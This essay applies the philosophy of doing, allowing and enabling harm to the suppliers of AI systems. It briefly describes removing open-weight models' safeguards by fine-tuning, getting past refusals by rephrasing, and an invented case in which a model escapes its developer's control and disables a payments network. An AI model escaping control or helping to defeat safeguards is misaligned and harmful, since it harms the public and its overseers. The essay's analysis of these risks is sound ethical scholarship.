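# Enabling Harm and the Duties of AI's Suppliers

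## What is enabling harm, and who supplies AI?

In moral philosophy, enabling harm means contributing to a harm by an action, such as removing a barrier or supplying a means, that is not connected to the victim by an unbroken sequence of events. Doing harm does involve such a sequence, while allowing harm means failing to stop a harm that one could have stopped and did not start. Philosophers developed the idea of enabling harm using small invented cases and then applied it to larger matters such as world poverty. It also fits the companies and researchers who supply the chips, computing services, published methods and finished models behind artificial intelligence (AI), since they rarely use these things to hurt anyone themselves but other people sometimes do.

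Three cases about a cart, which go back to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, show the difference. Woollard (2019), *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, gives the version from Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's book *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016). In Push, a cart stands at the top of a hill. Sue pushes it, and it rolls down and injures Bill, who is sitting at the bottom. In Stay Back, the cart is already rolling down. Sue could block it with a rock but doesn't, and it injures Bill. In Remove, the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. Sue takes the rock away, and the cart rolls on and injures Bill.

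Nearly everyone agrees that Sue harms Bill in Push and merely allows the harm in Stay Back. Remove is harder to classify. Barry and Øverland sort the cases with two tests. The first is whether Sue is relevant to the injury because of something she did or something she failed to do. The second is whether a complete causal process connects her action to the injury. Push passes both, since Sue acts and energy travels from her through the cart to Bill. Stay Back fails both. Remove passes the first because Sue moved the rock, but it fails the second. A causal process may run from Sue to the rock, but none runs from her through the cart to Bill. Barry and Øverland call this combination enabling harm.

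Under the test of process, removing an obstacle can count as doing harm. Suppose the cart is standing still at the top of the hill, held by a rock against its wheel, and Sue pulls the rock out. Barry and Øverland count this as doing harm because, although she doesn't push the cart, she releases its stored energy and starts the whole sequence. Woollard finds the focus on energy too narrow, since an online bank transfer or the passing of a law can be part of a chain that leads to harm, and neither has any momentum. She prefers to ask whether an unbroken sequence links the action to the harm. Her wording suits AI better, because much of what its suppliers provide is information.

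Ordinary people also find Remove hard to place. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) gave 240 online participants one cart case each and asked whether it was doing or allowing harm. Answers about Remove fell between those about Push and Stay Back. When the researchers gave another 240 people the further option of "enabling harm", it became the most common answer for Remove. It was chosen by 19 out of 30 when the man who moved the rock could not have known that anyone was in danger, and by 11 out of 30 when he did know, compared with 10 who chose doing harm. These figures overstate the evidence for a distinct third category, because 16 out of 30 also chose enabling for the version of Push where the man had no idea that anyone was at the bottom of the hill, even though he pushed the cart himself. Some participants were probably using the word to mean that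 he was not to blame.

The classification matters because most people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philosophers call the strength of a duty its stringency, and they measure it by how much a person could stand to lose, or others to gain, without that justifying a breach of the duty. Barry and colleagues use the example of a broken arm. You may not break a stranger's arm to save your own, or even to save the arms of two other people. But if a stranger's arm is about to break, and you could prevent this only by letting your own arm break or by abandoning two others to the same injury, letting it happen seems much more acceptable. The duty not to break arms is therefore more stringent than the duty to protect them. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, also includes in the definition of stringency what a duty requires of someone who has already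 broken it. A person who breaks another's arm owes substantial compensation, while one who stood by may owe little or nothing.

A duty to help can still be strong. If a shout would have saved the stranger's arm, staying silent is hard to excuse. The common view is only that people must be willing to give up more to avoid causing an injury than to prevent the same injury.

Warren Quinn, one of the view's main defenders, argued that if others could rightly injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to everybody. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the best-known case against it, from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones,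 who had planned to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Hardly anyone thinks better of Jones. Quinn replied that how hard an act is to justify is a separate matter from how bad it is when nothing justifies it. The police need less reason than a neighbour to enter a home without permission, but if neither has a good reason, the police break-in is, if anything, worse. If Quinn's reply works, a company could do something very bad by breaking a duty not to enable harm for no good reason, even if that duty is fairly easy to override.

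Philosophers disagree about how stringent that duty is. Some place enabling close to doing harm, while others treat it as a form of allowing harm. Enabling can also involve providing something rather than taking it away. Barry gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its own people. He argues that the seller enables harm by knowingly providing the means, and he considers this a particularly troubling way to contribute. AI's suppliers resemble the arms seller more than they resemble Sue, except that most of their customers are harmless and the suppliers often cannot tell which ones are not.

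### Four kinds of supplier

An AI product usually has many makers. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a general language model, and the app's developer adapts it using data from two unrelated hospitals. Others may add computing services. The paper argues that dividing the work this way blurs who is responsible for what. The question of enabling arises most sharply for chip makers, cloud providers, publishers of AI research, and those who release model weights.

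A modern AI model is a large network of connected nodes. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Developers train the model by feeding it examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. Training takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage of training for a large model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

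Chip makers sell their hardware outright, much of it to cloud companies and large AI developers. A chip maker can refuse the next order, but it has little control over chips it has already shipped. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud keep the machines in their own data centres and rent out time on them, to students and banks alike. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that nearly all AI products depend on these companies for computation, storage and networking. Unlike the other suppliers, a cloud provider keeps control of what it provides and can close an account as soon as it learns what the customer is doing.

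Publishers of AI research are universities, companies and individuals that publicly release papers, code and training methods. Most leading models use the same basic design, the transformer, which a newcomer can build because researchers described it openly. Publishers have no customer list, and anyone may read their work. They can withdraw a paper, but its readers keep what they learned.

Those who release model weights give away the trained model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a private machine and alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which is a further, much shorter round of training on selected examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. A developer that keeps its weights closed lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface, so every request passes through the developer's computers.

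Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures a developer takes to limit harmful use. Some safeguards are in the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malicious code. Others are external, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and staff or software that watch accounts for signs of abuse. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the filters off, and no one monitors what they do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disabling such external safeguards as trivial, and puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Closed models' safeguards stop most misuse, but users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by rephrasing the request or breaking it into small steps.

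One company can fill all these roles. Google designs AI chips, rents out cloud servers, publishes research and releases open-weight models, so it may have different duties for different parts of its business.

### Two cases

Two invented cases illustrate the roles of these suppliers. In the hospital case, a criminal group downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses to help with break-ins. The group rents cloud servers under the name of a made-up business and uses the model there to break into a hospital's network and lock the staff out of their records. The hospital turns ambulances away, and one patient dies on the longer drive to another emergency room. The developer that released the weights has never heard of the group, which is one small customer among the cloud provider's many.

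Most of this has happened somewhere. The US Health Management Academy counted more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026 (The National, *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?*, 2026). On 26 October 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system diverted ambulances and cancelled a day's clinic appointments after an intrusion (Help Net Security, *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack*, 2026). The article does not mention AI.

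An attack on a group of British schools the month before did show signs of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender concluded a person had set the goals and an AI model had done much of the mechanical work. Bitdefender inferred this largely from timing, because the attackers' corrected commands arrived 40 to 101 seconds apart whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite, which is not how people type. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show whose model the attackers used or how they got it.

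In the runaway case, nobody means any harm. A company rushing to catch up with its rivals buys a large stock of chips, follows published training methods, and builds a model that can operate computers by itself. It skips most of the testing. The model escapes the company's control, breaks into outside systems and brings down a payments network, and for several days people in three cities cannot buy food or medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The company needs either a great deal of money or a short cut such as distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one at far lower cost. Distillation takes fewer chips, so the company would depend less on the chip maker.

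On the definitions above, all four suppliers in these cases enable harm. Unlike Sue in Stay Back, each of them acted and contributed to what followed. The developer uploaded the weights, the cloud provider rented out the servers, the chip maker shipped the chips, and the researchers published their methods. Yet none seems to be in Sue's position in Push either. In the hospital case, the criminals' free choices come between the suppliers' acts and the patient's death, which makes the criminals what philosophers call intervening agents. The careless company also chose freely, but it chose only to take a risk, so the chip maker cannot use the excuse that someone else decided to do the harm.

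The suppliers also know far less than Sue did if she saw the cart heading for Bill. Their alternatives would have required very different sacrifices. The cloud provider could have checked that its customer was a real business. The developer could have prevented this use of its model by keeping the weights closed, but every student and small laboratory that relied on them would have lost access. The chip maker could have turned down a large sale, and the researchers could have held back methods that thousands of careful engineers also use. Nobody thinks that any of these suppliers may attack a hospital to avoid such losses. How much must they lose, and ask their honest customers to lose, to avoid helping someone else attack one?

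## Is enabling harm closer to doing it or to allowing it?

How much a supplier must give up depends partly on how to classify an act like Sue's in Remove. If taking away the rock counts as doing harm to Bill, she needs a very strong reason to do it. If she only allows him to come to harm, a much weaker reason may be enough. Philosophers have defended both answers, while some think the answer changes from case to case and others put enabling in its own category.

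Philosophers have argued mostly about removing barriers, because this is the simplest way to contribute to a harm that someone or something else has started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "safety net" cases, after an example in which someone pulls a net from beneath a falling person.

### Removal as a way of allowing harm

Philippa Foot opened the modern debate in 1967 with an article on abortion. She noticed that people think of an event as the outcome of a particular sequence, and she distinguished four ways a person can be related to a sequence that ends in harm. A person initiates the sequence by setting it going, as Sue does when she pushes the cart, and sustains it by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, as Sue would by giving the slowing cart another shove. A person enables it by removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and forbears to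 prevent it by failing to take a step that would have stopped it, such as putting a rock in the way. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it.

On Foot's account, a person can do harm by not acting and allow harm by acting. She pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, though he does nothing. In Remove, Sue acts by taking away the rock, but on this account she merely allows the injury, because the cart was already rolling and she didn't start it. Foot thought this mattered because negative rights protect people from interference, while positive rights entitle them to help, and it usually takes more to justify interfering with people than to justify withholding help. Interfering, she argued, means breaking into an existing sequence and starting a new one, and Sue starts no new sequence.

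Quinn objected to Foot's account with the example of a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man allows the death, yet it sounds odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger while the house was still warm. In her overview of the debate, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard answers that Foot's defenders should stop asking whether the danger came first. A driver who passes a man trapped on a hillside allows his death whether the fatal boulder is already rolling or starts several hours later. They should ask instead whether the sequence leading to the death is suitably independent of the driver. This can't mean that it would have run its course whatever he did, since he could have freed the man. Woollard finds Foot's account the most promising available but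 unfinished, because Foot never explained what sort of independence it requires.

Samuel Rickless defends Foot's verdict for removals of barriers in general. The obvious counterexample is Jeff McMahan's case Burning Building (Enemy). A man jumps from the top of a burning building, and a firefighter places a self-standing net beneath him before leaving to do other work. The man's enemy takes the net away, and the man dies. Most people would say that the enemy killed him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. Suppose instead that the firefighter moves the net because several other people need it more. She seems only to allow the jumper's death, and Rickless thinks the same of a passer-by who moves the net for that reason.

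Woollard tested this reply with two cases in which the person who removes the net has the same decent motive. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in another burning building nearby. Woollard thinks he may move his own net, since he merely refuses to let someone else use it, but may not take a net that belongs to the falling person, since he then does harm. Rickless could answer that taking a stranger's net is also theft, which makes the act worse without making it a killing. But people may normally take a stranger's property to save a life, so the theft alone can hardly explain why this man may not.

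Rickless treats another counterexample, Gallows, differently. An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever. The lever only removes the floor, but pulling it is plainly killing. Rickless agrees, and says Gallows isn't a safety net case because nothing was threatening the man until the trapdoor opened, so whoever pulls the lever initiates the sequence. This fits awkwardly with his treatment of the neighbour's furnace, where he finds a threat already present in the worsening weather and the old man's weakness to cold. A man with a noose round his neck seems to be in at least as much danger as a man in a warm house.

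### Removal as a way of doing harm

On Quinn's account, people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow harm when that contribution is a failure to act. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps explain the harm only by explaining the other. Woollard illustrates this with a mountain rescue worker who drives two injured men to hospital past a third man in the path of a boulder. The driving helps explain the third man's death only by explaining why the worker didn't stop to help. The failure to help is the more direct contribution, so the worker allows the death. In Remove, Sue's most direct contribution is taking the rock away, so she does harm.

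Bennett reached the same verdict about Remove by counting alternatives. Roughly, Sue does harm if Bill would have been safe under most of the alternatives open to her at that moment. In Remove, she could have sat down, waved or walked home, and the rock would have stopped the cart. In Stay Back, almost anything she did would have left Bill injured. The test gives strange results when a harm depends on someone keeping still. Quinn imagined a case in which Henry can kill Bill by staying motionless, because dust will then settle on a tiny electrical circuit and set off an explosion, while any movement would prevent it. By Bennett's count, Henry does harm if he stays still, though he seems only to allow it.

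Treating every removal as doing harm fits what most people think about the enemy and about whoever pulls the lever in Gallows. It also explains why fatally shooting someone is killing them rather than letting them die, even though, as Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, the trigger in many guns fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. Anyone who says that removals are never doings has to explain why pulling the trigger is still doing harm, presumably in the way Rickless explains Gallows.

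Two other cases are much harder for Quinn. In McMahan's Impoverished Village, you have given your accountant full control of your affairs. Because of a misunderstanding, he is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save lives in a distant village, and you phone to tell him not to. In Rickless's Hospital, a doctor has just put a patient on a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without one. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five.

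You and the doctor both act, and on Quinn's test you both do harm. Yet the phone call looks like a roundabout way of declining to give money, and the doctor seems to be choosing whom to treat. If the call counted as doing harm, you would need about as strong a reason to keep your own money as to kill someone for the same amount. Quinn allowed that his account might need what he called special amendments for active withdrawals of help, but, as Woollard notes, he never explained them.

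These cases are less of a problem for Bennett, because he doesn't believe doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it. He thinks it is worse to bring about a harm that one could easily have avoided, and that people mistake this for a difference between doing and allowing. Saving the villagers would have cost you a tenth of your income, which would explain why the phone call seems less bad than a killing. If Bennett is right, calling an AI supplier's conduct "doing harm" adds nothing to the case against it, and we should ask only how easily the supplier could have avoided the harm.

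Hospital matters in practice to doctors, because most medical ethics relies on what Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, calls the Standard View. On this view, a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die and does not kill. Bronner argues that people can understand "killing" and "causing death" in two ways, and that in the relevant sense the Standard View escapes the usual criticisms, although some problems remain. In the narrower sense, people cause a death only if their behaviour counts as doing rather than allowing. This answers the objection that switching off a machine obviously causes death, but it doesn't explain why the doctor's act counts as allowing.

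### When it depends on the barrier

McMahan used pairs of cases to argue that no single verdict will fit. An enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a respirator seems to kill the patient, while a doctor who switches off the same machine with official approval seems to let the patient die. McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, set out to find the empirical criteria that govern how we use these two concepts, and he settled on three factors:

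- whether the person who removes the barrier is also the person who provided it
- whether the barrier sustains itself or needs more from that person
- whether the barrier is already working

On McMahan's rule, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided it and it either needs continuing support or isn't working yet. Otherwise, it counts as doing harm. The enemy in Burning Building didn't provide the net, so he does harm by moving it. The firefighter did provide it, and although it stands up by itself, it hasn't caught anyone yet, so she allows harm if she moves it. A second firefighter who moves it also allows harm, because McMahan lets members of a team count as one agent for this purpose. The doctor in Hospital provided the respirator, which needs the doctor's continuing support, so the doctor allows harm by removing it. In Impoverished Village, the money is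 yours and nobody has received it, so you allow harm by withdrawing it.

The Gallows case is a problem for McMahan if the person who pulls the lever also owns the trapdoor. He then provides the barrier that keeps the victim alive, and because the barrier depends on the continued use of his property, it may not count as self-sustaining. If it doesn't, McMahan's rule implies that he only allows harm, which hardly anyone would accept.

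Under McMahan's rule, a developer that stops monitoring the accounts on its own service allows whatever harm follows, because it withdraws a barrier that it provided and that needs constant work. Trained refusals keep working without further effort once they are in a model's weights, so a developer that removed them from a model already in use would be doing harm, leaving aside the free choice of whoever then misused the model. It is hard to believe that these two decisions differ so much morally. Someone who had relied on the safeguards would probably care more about whether the developer knew what would happen.

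For Woollard, whether removing a barrier counts as doing or allowing harm depends on who has a claim to the barrier. In her case Drive-Away, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on a slope, and a parked car is in its path. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder crushes Victor. She says that if the car belongs to Bob, he enables harm, which she counts as a way of allowing it, but if it belongs to Victor, Bob does harm. Suppose a snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once. She thinks he may take his own car and leave Victor exposed, but may not take Victor's.

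On her account, the absence of a barrier is normally too insubstantial to be a link in the sequence that leads to a harm, and is only a condition that lets the sequence continue. Ownership changes this, because by default other people leave alone property we are using. When Bob takes Victor's car, its absence becomes a link, and an unbroken sequence runs from Bob to Victor's death. In her overview, she fits this into Foot's scheme by saying that someone who removes the victim's own barrier sustains the sequence.

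The case of Victor's car is therefore a problem for Rickless, who would have to say that Bob merely allows the death. It is also a problem for Barry and Øverland, who seem to treat every removal as enabling. They could reply that Bob enables harm in both versions, but needs a better reason to take the car when it is Victor's. Woollard rejects this order of explanation. In her view, Bob must make greater sacrifices to avoid taking Victor's car *because* taking it would count as harming Victor.

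Woollard uses facts about property to decide who does harm, which may seem circular, since the distinction was meant to help decide what people may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if doing harm is worse by definition, the claim that it is worse becomes trivial. Woollard avoids the plainest form of this mistake because she builds in facts about ownership but not the wrongness of the act. Another objection is that property rights lapse in an emergency, which she disputes in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015). Ownership also doesn't settle cases where the barrier belongs to neither party, as in Burning Building (Enemy), where the net presumably belongs to the fire service. But Woollard speaks of claims that don't depend on need, with ownership as one example, so she could say that a person has such a claim to a net that someone has set up for him.

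Woollard doesn't think that Bob is on a par with a bystander, even when the car is his own. If a man pulled away his own net to protect its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call it murder, but they wouldn't say the same of someone who refused to bring a net. Woollard explains the difference by holding that the distinction between doing and allowing harm and the distinction between acting and not acting both matter morally. When Bob drives his own car, he only allows harm, which is better than doing it, but he does so by acting, which is worse than not acting.

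### A third category

Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Barry and Øverland all hold that removing a barrier is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it, but they disagree about what follows. Hanser, who calls it preventing people from being saved, thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm if other things are equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. His moral conclusions are close to McMahan's.

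Hall argues that the moral status of denying resources depends largely on who has a right to them, which isn't true of pushing someone or of standing by. He also thinks that the constraints on ordinary harming rest on rights people have before any political arrangements exist, while the constraints on denying resources do not. If so, law and policy would matter much more to what a company may withhold or withdraw than to what it may do to someone directly.

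Barry and Øverland place enabling harm between doing and allowing it. Nearly everyone agrees about Push and Stay Back, and still agrees when the story changes what Sue knew, what she intended or how much she would have had to sacrifice to avoid the injury. People disagree about Remove, and the same changes shift their answers. Barry and Øverland take this as a sign that Remove has one of the two ingredients of doing harm but lacks the other, the complete causal process.

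Barry and Øverland also give a moral reason for placing enabling between doing and allowing. Someone who enables harm, like someone who does it, gives rise to a loss for another person, and someone who merely allows harm normally doesn't. But enablers have less control than doers over whether they give rise to the loss, since they depend on a process that is not theirs. Barry and Øverland conclude that people must accept a greater burden to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, though a smaller one than to avoid doing it.

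They can handle Gallows easily. Opening the trapdoor releases the stored energy of a man who is standing still, just as Sue releases the stored energy of a stationary cart when she pulls the rock from under its wheel, so whoever pulls the lever does harm. Burning Building (Enemy) is harder for them, because the man is already falling and the enemy therefore counts as an enabler. Many people will find that too mild. But the classification settles only how strong a reason would justify the act, and the enemy has no justifying reason. As Quinn argued about the police break-in, an unjustified act that would have been easier to justify can be just as bad as one that would have been harder to justify.

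Woollard accepts much of this account but doubts that it is complete. In their first test, Barry and Øverland ask how Sue is relevant to the injury, a question adapted from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought that there is no answer to how a person allowed something. Woollard disagrees, because when she fails to collect her children on time, her husband wants to know whether she was struggling with a broken-down car or playing with a puppy. Barry and Øverland's wording avoids this problem, but they don't explain how to pick out the relevant fact about Sue's behaviour or how to tell whether that fact is about doing something or not doing it, and their test requires both.

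She also separates three groups of cases that they treat as one: cases people disagree about, cases where somebody removes a barrier, and cases where an action contributes to harm without an unbroken sequence linking the two. If taking Victor's car is doing harm, then removing a barrier isn't always enabling, and disagreement about one kind of removal would show little about another. This matters for AI, where contributions to harm vary much more than they do in the hillside cases.

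### Arguments from self-defence and reliance

Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, argues against the view that they are. He argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it in cases of self-defence, and in cases where people act on a reasonable belief that some obstacle to harm will stay in place or that someone will put one there.

In one example of the appeal to self-defence, Victor is sheltering from a boulder behind a wall that Bob is about to knock down. It seems that Victor may injure Bob if that is the only way to stop him. If there is no wall and Bob refuses to build one, it is much less clear that Victor may injure him to make him build it. This suggests Victor has a stronger claim against Bob's knocking the wall down than against his failing to build one. The example is most convincing when the wall isn't Bob's. If Bob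 owns it and needs the stones to protect his own family, Victor's right to injure him looks doubtful. Self-defence may therefore support McMahan and Woollard better than it supports a verdict on all enabling.

The appeal to reliance works in a similar way. A walker takes a path below a cliff because a fence catches falling rocks. Someone removes the fence without warning, and a rock hits her. She would have taken another route if there had been no fence, so removing it made a sensible choice dangerous. Someone who never built a fence would not have misled her in this way. Defenders of equivalence could reply that the wrong is betraying her trust, which a person can also do through inaction. A lifeguard who promises to watch the swimmers and then goes home betrays people who relied on his protection, but he only allows them to drown.

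Lippert-Rasmussen also criticises some of the cases that philosophers use to support equivalence. Some are too much like the trolley problem, in which a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Many people think the bystander may do this, although it kills the one. Since people also accept killing in such cases, they are weak evidence that enabling is especially easy to justify. Other cases, he argues, depend on the idea of a completely stable situation, which he finds elusive.

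### What survey answers can show

The cart experiments by Barry and colleagues bear on the third category. The participants were American workers on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Besides Push, Stay Back and Remove, the experiments included a case called Interpose. A cart starts rolling by accident, and a man at the bottom of the hill could get out of its way, but another man puts down a rock that blocks his escape. In half the versions, the agent knew that someone would get hurt and could easily have avoided it, while in the other half he didn't know and couldn't have been expected to.

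When participants could choose only between doing and allowing, 63% of those who read Remove chose doing if the agent knew, and 80% chose allowing if he didn't. In a third experiment, another 240 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the agent should compensate the injured man. The table gives the number out of 30 who chose "enabling" when the second experiment offered that option, and the average rating in the third.

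| Case | Chose "enabling", agent knew | Chose "enabling", agent didn't know | Compensation, agent knew | Compensation, agent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 4 | 16 | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Interpose | 16 | 23 | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Remove | 11 | 19 | 5.87 | 2.50 |
| Stay Back | 6 | 5 | 4.27 | 2.63 |

Interpose gives the best evidence for a category of enabling, since people were clearly more likely to choose "enabling" for it than for Push or Stay Back. The evidence from Remove is weaker. People chose "enabling" significantly more often for Remove than for Stay Back, but the difference between Remove and Push narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

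In the compensation ratings, a man who knowingly moved or placed the rock owed almost as much as one who knowingly pushed the cart, and considerably more than one who knowingly stood by. A man who moved or placed it without knowing that anyone was in danger owed no more than an ignorant bystander, though one who innocently pushed the cart still owed a good deal. On compensation, then, people treated knowing enablers much like doers and innocent enablers much like allowers. AI's suppliers usually fall between knowing and innocent enablers, since they know that some customers will cause harm but not which ones.

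Survey answers are reasonable evidence of how people use words and whom they hold responsible, but weaker evidence that a middle category exists. When 63% call an act doing and 37% call it allowing, each group may be sure of its answer, with nobody thinking the act lies in between. The word "enabling" also seems partly to express a judgement about blame, as the answers about the innocent push suggested. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that moral appraisal affects whether people describe conduct as doing or allowing. With 30 people per version, the lack of a significant difference between Push and Remove doesn't show that people regard them as equal.

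Most philosophers who defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm say they are describing common-sense morality, so it would be odd for them to ignore such answers. But people can be wrong about particular cases. Colombo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm. She considers it reliable in standard cases and less so in unusual or thinly described ones. A story of a few sentences about a cart and a rock is arguably both. The ratings also concern what someone owes after an injury, not how much he should have given up to avoid it, which is the other half of stringency.

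### Barriers that carry the harm

Recent work has moved from removing barriers to contaminating them. On the usual view, a pregnant woman who drinks, smokes or eats risky foods does harm, and so breaks one of the strictest moral rules. Kingma and Woollard (2024), in *Can You Do Harm to Your Fetus?*, reply that she acts on her own body, which protects and sustains the fetus, and that the fetus suffers only because it is using that protection. They call this contaminating a barrier, and hold that it differs morally from standard cases like Push. Anyone who thinks she acts wrongly must therefore argue that she has special obligations to the fetus, rather than simply say that she "does harm", which they call a justificatory bypass.

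Reed and Hershenov (2026), in *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*, agree that these cases differ from Push, where the victim doesn't depend on the person who pushes. But they think this difference settles little, because harming someone who depends on your support may be less wrong than harming a stranger and still be a blameworthy way of doing harm. They also argue that the public already judges this way, since people condemn a woman whose drinking damages her future child less harshly than a drunk driver who causes a similar injury to someone else's child.

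The online discussion published with their critique produced sharper counterexamples. One contributor raised thalidomide, which doctors once prescribed for morning sickness and which can cause birth defects after a single dose. It is hard to believe that giving it to a pregnant woman merely spoils a barrier. Hershenov imagines a poisoner who builds up a tolerance to arsenic and then gives blood to an anaemic enemy. The enemy depends on the transfusion, yet the donor plainly poisons him. Kingma and Woollard could say that the poisoner gives the blood *in order to* harm, while the pregnant woman is already providing her body and would have to change her life to keep it safe. The example still shows that a person can do harm by providing something useful.

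### From removing to supplying

Most of this argument concerns people who take something away, whereas AI's suppliers mostly hand something over. Foot's four relations do not obviously cover someone who provides a tool that another person uses to start a harmful sequence. Quinn's test, taken literally, would count every seller as doing harm, since the sale is the seller's most direct contribution. McMahan's factors and Woollard's point about ownership apply well to decisions about safeguards but are of little help with a sale of chips. Barry and Øverland's definition extends to suppliers more naturally, because it requires only an action relevant to the harm and a break in the process that leads to the victim. In Remove, that break is only the absence of a rock, but when a company sells chips or releases model weights, the break usually includes a person who decides what to do with them.

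## How responsible is a supplier when someone else chooses to do the harm?

Rickless defines enabling harm as withdrawing an obstacle that would have stopped a harmful sequence already under way, as Sue does when she takes the rock out of the rolling cart's path. When the developer in the hospital case uploads the weights, nobody is attacking the hospital, and the criminal group may not exist yet. The developer provides a tool that other people later use to start a harmful sequence, and it doesn't remove any obstacle. So even if Rickless is right that enabling, as he defines it, is no worse than allowing, it would take a further argument to show the same about supplying a tool.

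### Supplying a means

Foot's scheme covers some kinds of supply. A cloud provider whose servers keep an attack running for days arguably sustains it, which Foot counts as doing harm. But the developer finished its part before the attack began, so it neither sustained the attack nor removed a barrier. It initiated the harmful sequence only if that sequence began with the upload and includes the criminals' decisions.

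Woollard's account, by contrast, risks covering too much. In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Woollard says that people do harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from their behaviour to the harm. A fact is substantial if it is positive, meaning that something is the case rather than not the case, or if it goes against what everybody takes for granted. The absence of Bob's own car from the boulder's path is a negative fact, so it breaks the chain. But when a developer supplies a model, the facts are positive: the developer posted the weights, the group downloaded them and altered the model, and the model found a way into the hospital's network. Unless the criminals' choice breaks the chain, the developer harmed the patient in the same sense that Sue harms Bill by pushing the cart. Hardly anyone would say that of a developer that has never heard of the group.

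Barry and Øverland's definition covers sellers more easily. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry tests whether an enabler has given rise to a victim's loss by considering what would have happened if the enabler had not been around. If a dictator's victims would have been safe without the country that sold him arms, that country gave rise to their loss, and they can tell it so. They can't say this to a country that sold him nothing and did nothing to help them.

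This complaint also applies to Sue in Remove, so it doesn't explain why Barry singles out knowingly supplying the means as an especially problematic way to enable harm. A likely reason is that the seller equips someone while knowing what he plans to do. Sue exposes Bill to one cart that was already rolling, while the arms seller gives the dictator the power to hurt victims of his choosing again and again. The seller's knowledge matters a great deal here, because a seller who didn't know the dictator's purpose would be an ordinary merchant whose customer misused the goods.

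In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) says that one person's act contributes to a harm through another person's agency when the act significantly raises the probability that the other will voluntarily do something that causes the harm, when the other would not have done it and the harm would not have happened without the act, and when the first person knows this or is in a position to know it. This definition doesn't require a barrier or a sequence already in motion. He avoids saying that the first person *causes* the harm because philosophers who think of causes as physical processes might deny it, though those who think of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened would accept it. The second condition excludes an AI developer's release if the criminals could have used another model just as easily, although Bazargan-Forward says that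 he is setting such complications aside, not excusing anyone because of them.

### The claim that a free choice breaks the chain

English and American law traditionally answer the question Woollard's definition leaves open with what Bazargan-Forward calls the Voluntary Intervention Principle, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated in *Causation in the Law*. Normally, a person is not criminally responsible for a harm if someone who is not acting with them then intervenes freely, deliberately and with full information, and either intends the harm or recklessly risks it. The legal scholar Glanville Williams added that the second person must be old enough, of sound mind, and free of pressure created by the first. The criminals in the hospital case presumably meet all these conditions. On this view, they are responsible for the patient's death, and the developer and the cloud provider are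 no more responsible for it than the factory that made the criminals' chairs.

Many people find this natural. Sanford Kadish, a scholar of criminal law, called it part of an ingrained view of the world, though he admitted that its source was "a bit mysterious". Hart and Honoré defended it with the theory that people are themselves the origin of what they do. A related thought is that treating the attack as an effect of the download would deny that the criminals decided anything.

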